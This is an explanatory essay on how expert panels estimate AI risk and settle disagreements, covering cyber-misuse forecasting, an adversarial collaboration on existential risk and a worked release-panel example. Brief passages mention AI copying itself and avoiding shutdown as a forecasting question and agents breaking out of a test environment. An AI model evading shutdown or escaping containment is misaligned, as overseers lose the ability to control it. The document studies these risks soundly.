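In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI models add to the damage from cyberattacks. They divided the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For one scenario, they showed cybersecurity experts the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model could solve and asked how access to the model would change each factor. Superforecasters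 led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

Breaking the risk down like this helps a divided panel because two people who disagree about the total may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers. In the study, experts' estimates of quantities such as attempts and damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. They also differed greatly in how confident they were. According to the models, AI available in 2025 raised the risk in seven of the study's nine scenarios.

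Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, could require 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, and the process took weeks or months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that few experts understand both how developers build AI and the field in which it might do harm.

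To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were close to the human experts', but it predicted a lower total risk and was less uncertain, especially about more capable models. A developer that replaced its experts with such a panel could therefore be reassured about the models that worried them most. The researchers assumed that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so their figures describe the risk before safeguards. A release panel would still have to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

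### When sceptics and worriers work together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree jointly design decisive tests, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the Persuasion Tournament moved neither side much. The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a version of adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023.

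For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

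The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six who lowered their estimates cited government and public reactions to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups differed more on how much to trust long chains of theoretical reasoning and on how fast the world usually changes.

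The participants and organisers also produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives median answers for some of the questions that mattered most to each group. Every column of figures except the first gives estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
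|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same finding | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their views | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| War between major powers | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |

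The question about copying and shutdown was among the best for bringing the sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering it would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. Sceptics would take a positive finding seriously, but they thought one very unlikely. Each group also gave great weight to whether people it trusted would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That seems right for the group in that study, but it isn't always true. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1 per cent, and Bob, who puts it at 40. Both would say 90 per cent if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and under 1 per cent if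 it didn't. They disagree only about whether AI will transform the economy by then, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk.

The study had few participants, all chosen because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary reviewers might converge more. People whose risk estimates differ widely may also still agree on policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A panel should check whether its members' estimates fall on different sides of the company's limit before it spends eight weeks discussing them.

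### Facilitators, critics, arbiters and monitoring committees

Most of these procedures need a facilitator who runs the process without taking a side. The facilitator collects the private estimates, makes sure the person with the unusual answer gets to explain it, and stops the chair from summarising too early. Neither Murray and colleagues nor Rosenberg and colleagues compared moderated groups with similar unmoderated ones, so their studies don't measure how much facilitators help. In a 1996 experiment by Nicole Oxley, Mary Dzindolet and Paul Paulus, brainstorming groups with well-trained facilitators produced more ideas than groups without them. This result is encouraging, although judging a risk is harder than producing ideas.

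A panel can assign a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that this led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. Sincere disagreement appears to work better. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published an experiment in which 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, chose what to read before making a business decision. Groups with real disagreement were less inclined than groups with a devil's advocate to read only what supported their preference.

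People probably discount a critic who was assigned to object, and one who sincerely objects may try harder. If a Larkfield reviewer believes Heron is dangerous, the company should give her time and data instead of asking a colleague to argue her position. An assigned critic is most useful when everyone agrees. Anthropic's internal critics are assigned to find flaws, but they may well believe what they write.

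An arbiter rules on whether evidence meets a test that both sides accepted beforehand. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work better towards goals they helped to set. In the 1980s they designed joint experiments with Edwin Locke as the go-between, and in 1988 they traced much of the conflict to how the goals were assigned. Erez's experimenters had curtly told people their goals, while Latham's had explained the reasons. In 2001 Barbara Mellers arbitrated a dispute between Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman about errors in judging probabilities. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on the experiments but still interpreted the results differently.

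More recently, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) tested three rival theories about politics and people's willingness to revise their beliefs, in two preregistered studies of 6,181 people. These cases show that opponents can agree on a test, but not how often doing so ends the argument. The wording of the test matters a great deal. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, for example, a concerned forecaster might have counted it towards the question about avoiding shutdown, and a sceptic might not have. A third person should decide whether such an event counts.

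Clinical trials have the most developed version of this role. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results while a trial is running, when the researchers usually can't see which treatment group is doing better. It can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The committee uses stopping rules set in advance because repeated checks increase the chance of a false positive. If it tested a useless drug five times during a trial, each time with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent. The rules therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

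In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone treatment with 16,608 women, breast cancers in the treated group crossed such a boundary in 2002. The committee recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, about three years early, and the trial stopped. Committees don't apply these rules mechanically, and this one also weighed the treatment's overall harms and benefits, but the rule made it much harder for members to explain the cancers away.

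A release panel has no control group and may see no early cases of the harm it fears most. It can still set a stopping rule before a limited launch, for instance that three confirmed attacks through Heron in the first month will end the launch. Someone who doesn't work on sales should count the attacks.

### Would another panel agree?

Two equally well-run panels may reach different verdicts on the same question. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about 26 per cent of them, and one committee rejected more than half the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on roughly 35 per cent, so the reviewers did only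 a little better than chance.

Discussion may increase disagreement between panels. In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced reviewers assess the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another. Navajas and colleagues saw the same pattern in their groups.

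Conferences have to choose among many papers of similar quality, so their disagreement rates probably overstate how often two release panels would disagree about a plainly safe or plainly dangerous model. The comparison is fair for borderline cases. Larkfield could sometimes give the same file to two panels that don't communicate. If they disagreed, the chief executive would learn that either panel's unanimity had depended partly on who its members were.

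### A split panel, step by step

Larkfield now wants to put a new model, Egret, on general sale. Its internal auditor, who has no vote, runs an IDEA procedure. She gives the five reviewers one precisely worded question: if Larkfield launches Egret on 1 March, how likely is it that within a year somebody will use it in an attack that does at least $100 million of damage and would have been impossible with models already on sale?

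The reviewers read the file and privately send her their ranges, best guesses and reasons. The best guesses run from 0.3 to 6 per cent, and Larkfield's limit is still 1 per cent. She circulates the answers labelled A to E.

In the discussion, she asks for reasons before anyone defends a number. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and she uses the same categories. Reviewer D had misunderstood the question and included attacks that existing models already make possible. Reviewer C was worried that nobody had tested the filter in languages other than English. An engineer tests it overnight and finds that it works about as well in five other languages as in English. All five panel members accept the 1 per cent limit, so they have no moral disagreement.

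The remaining dispute is causal. D and E think that somebody with no security training who got past the filter could use Egret to carry out a complete attack on a defended network. A, B and C think such a person would get stuck between steps. Egret's evaluations covered only isolated flaws, so the reviewers can't settle the question from the file. After a second round of private estimates, three reviewers' estimates are still under the limit and two are well over it.

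The auditor asks the reviewers what result would change their minds. They agree to give 12 programmers without security training a version of Egret that never refuses, and a week to break into a sealed copy of a hospital's network. Egret passes if no more than two succeed. Before the test starts, each reviewer writes down how likely a pass is and what they would believe after either result.

| Reviewer | First estimate | Second estimate | Chance of a pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
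|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.4% | 90% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 90% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| C | 0.8% | 0.7% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| D | 6% | 4% | 40% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| E | 4% | 3% | 50% | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The auditor checks that each reviewer's answers are consistent. The two final estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, must average out to the reviewer's current one. For D, 0.4 × 0.7 plus 0.6 × 6.2 gives 4 per cent, which matches her current estimate. The table shows that the test is worth running, because a pass would put all five reviewers below the limit and a failure would put all five above it. If D had written that no result could bring her below 1 per cent, Larkfield would know that this test couldn't produce agreement.

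The auditor then writes the record, and each side approves the description of its own view. The record contains the question, both sets of estimates, the two points the members settled and the one they still dispute. For the test, it lists the hospital network, the threshold, the date and the outside security researcher who will arbitrate. It also includes a warning that 12 people are a small sample, since Egret would pass about 39 per cent of the time even if one such programmer in four could break in. Until the result arrives, only vetted security firms may use Egret. The chief executive and the board receive the record before she decides anything.

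Three of the programmers get in, but one used a password that an engineer had left on the network by mistake. The written specification doesn't include that password, so the arbiter rules that this break-in doesn't count. That leaves two, and the test passes. Without the specification, D could reasonably have counted the disputed break-in and A could as reasonably have excluded it.
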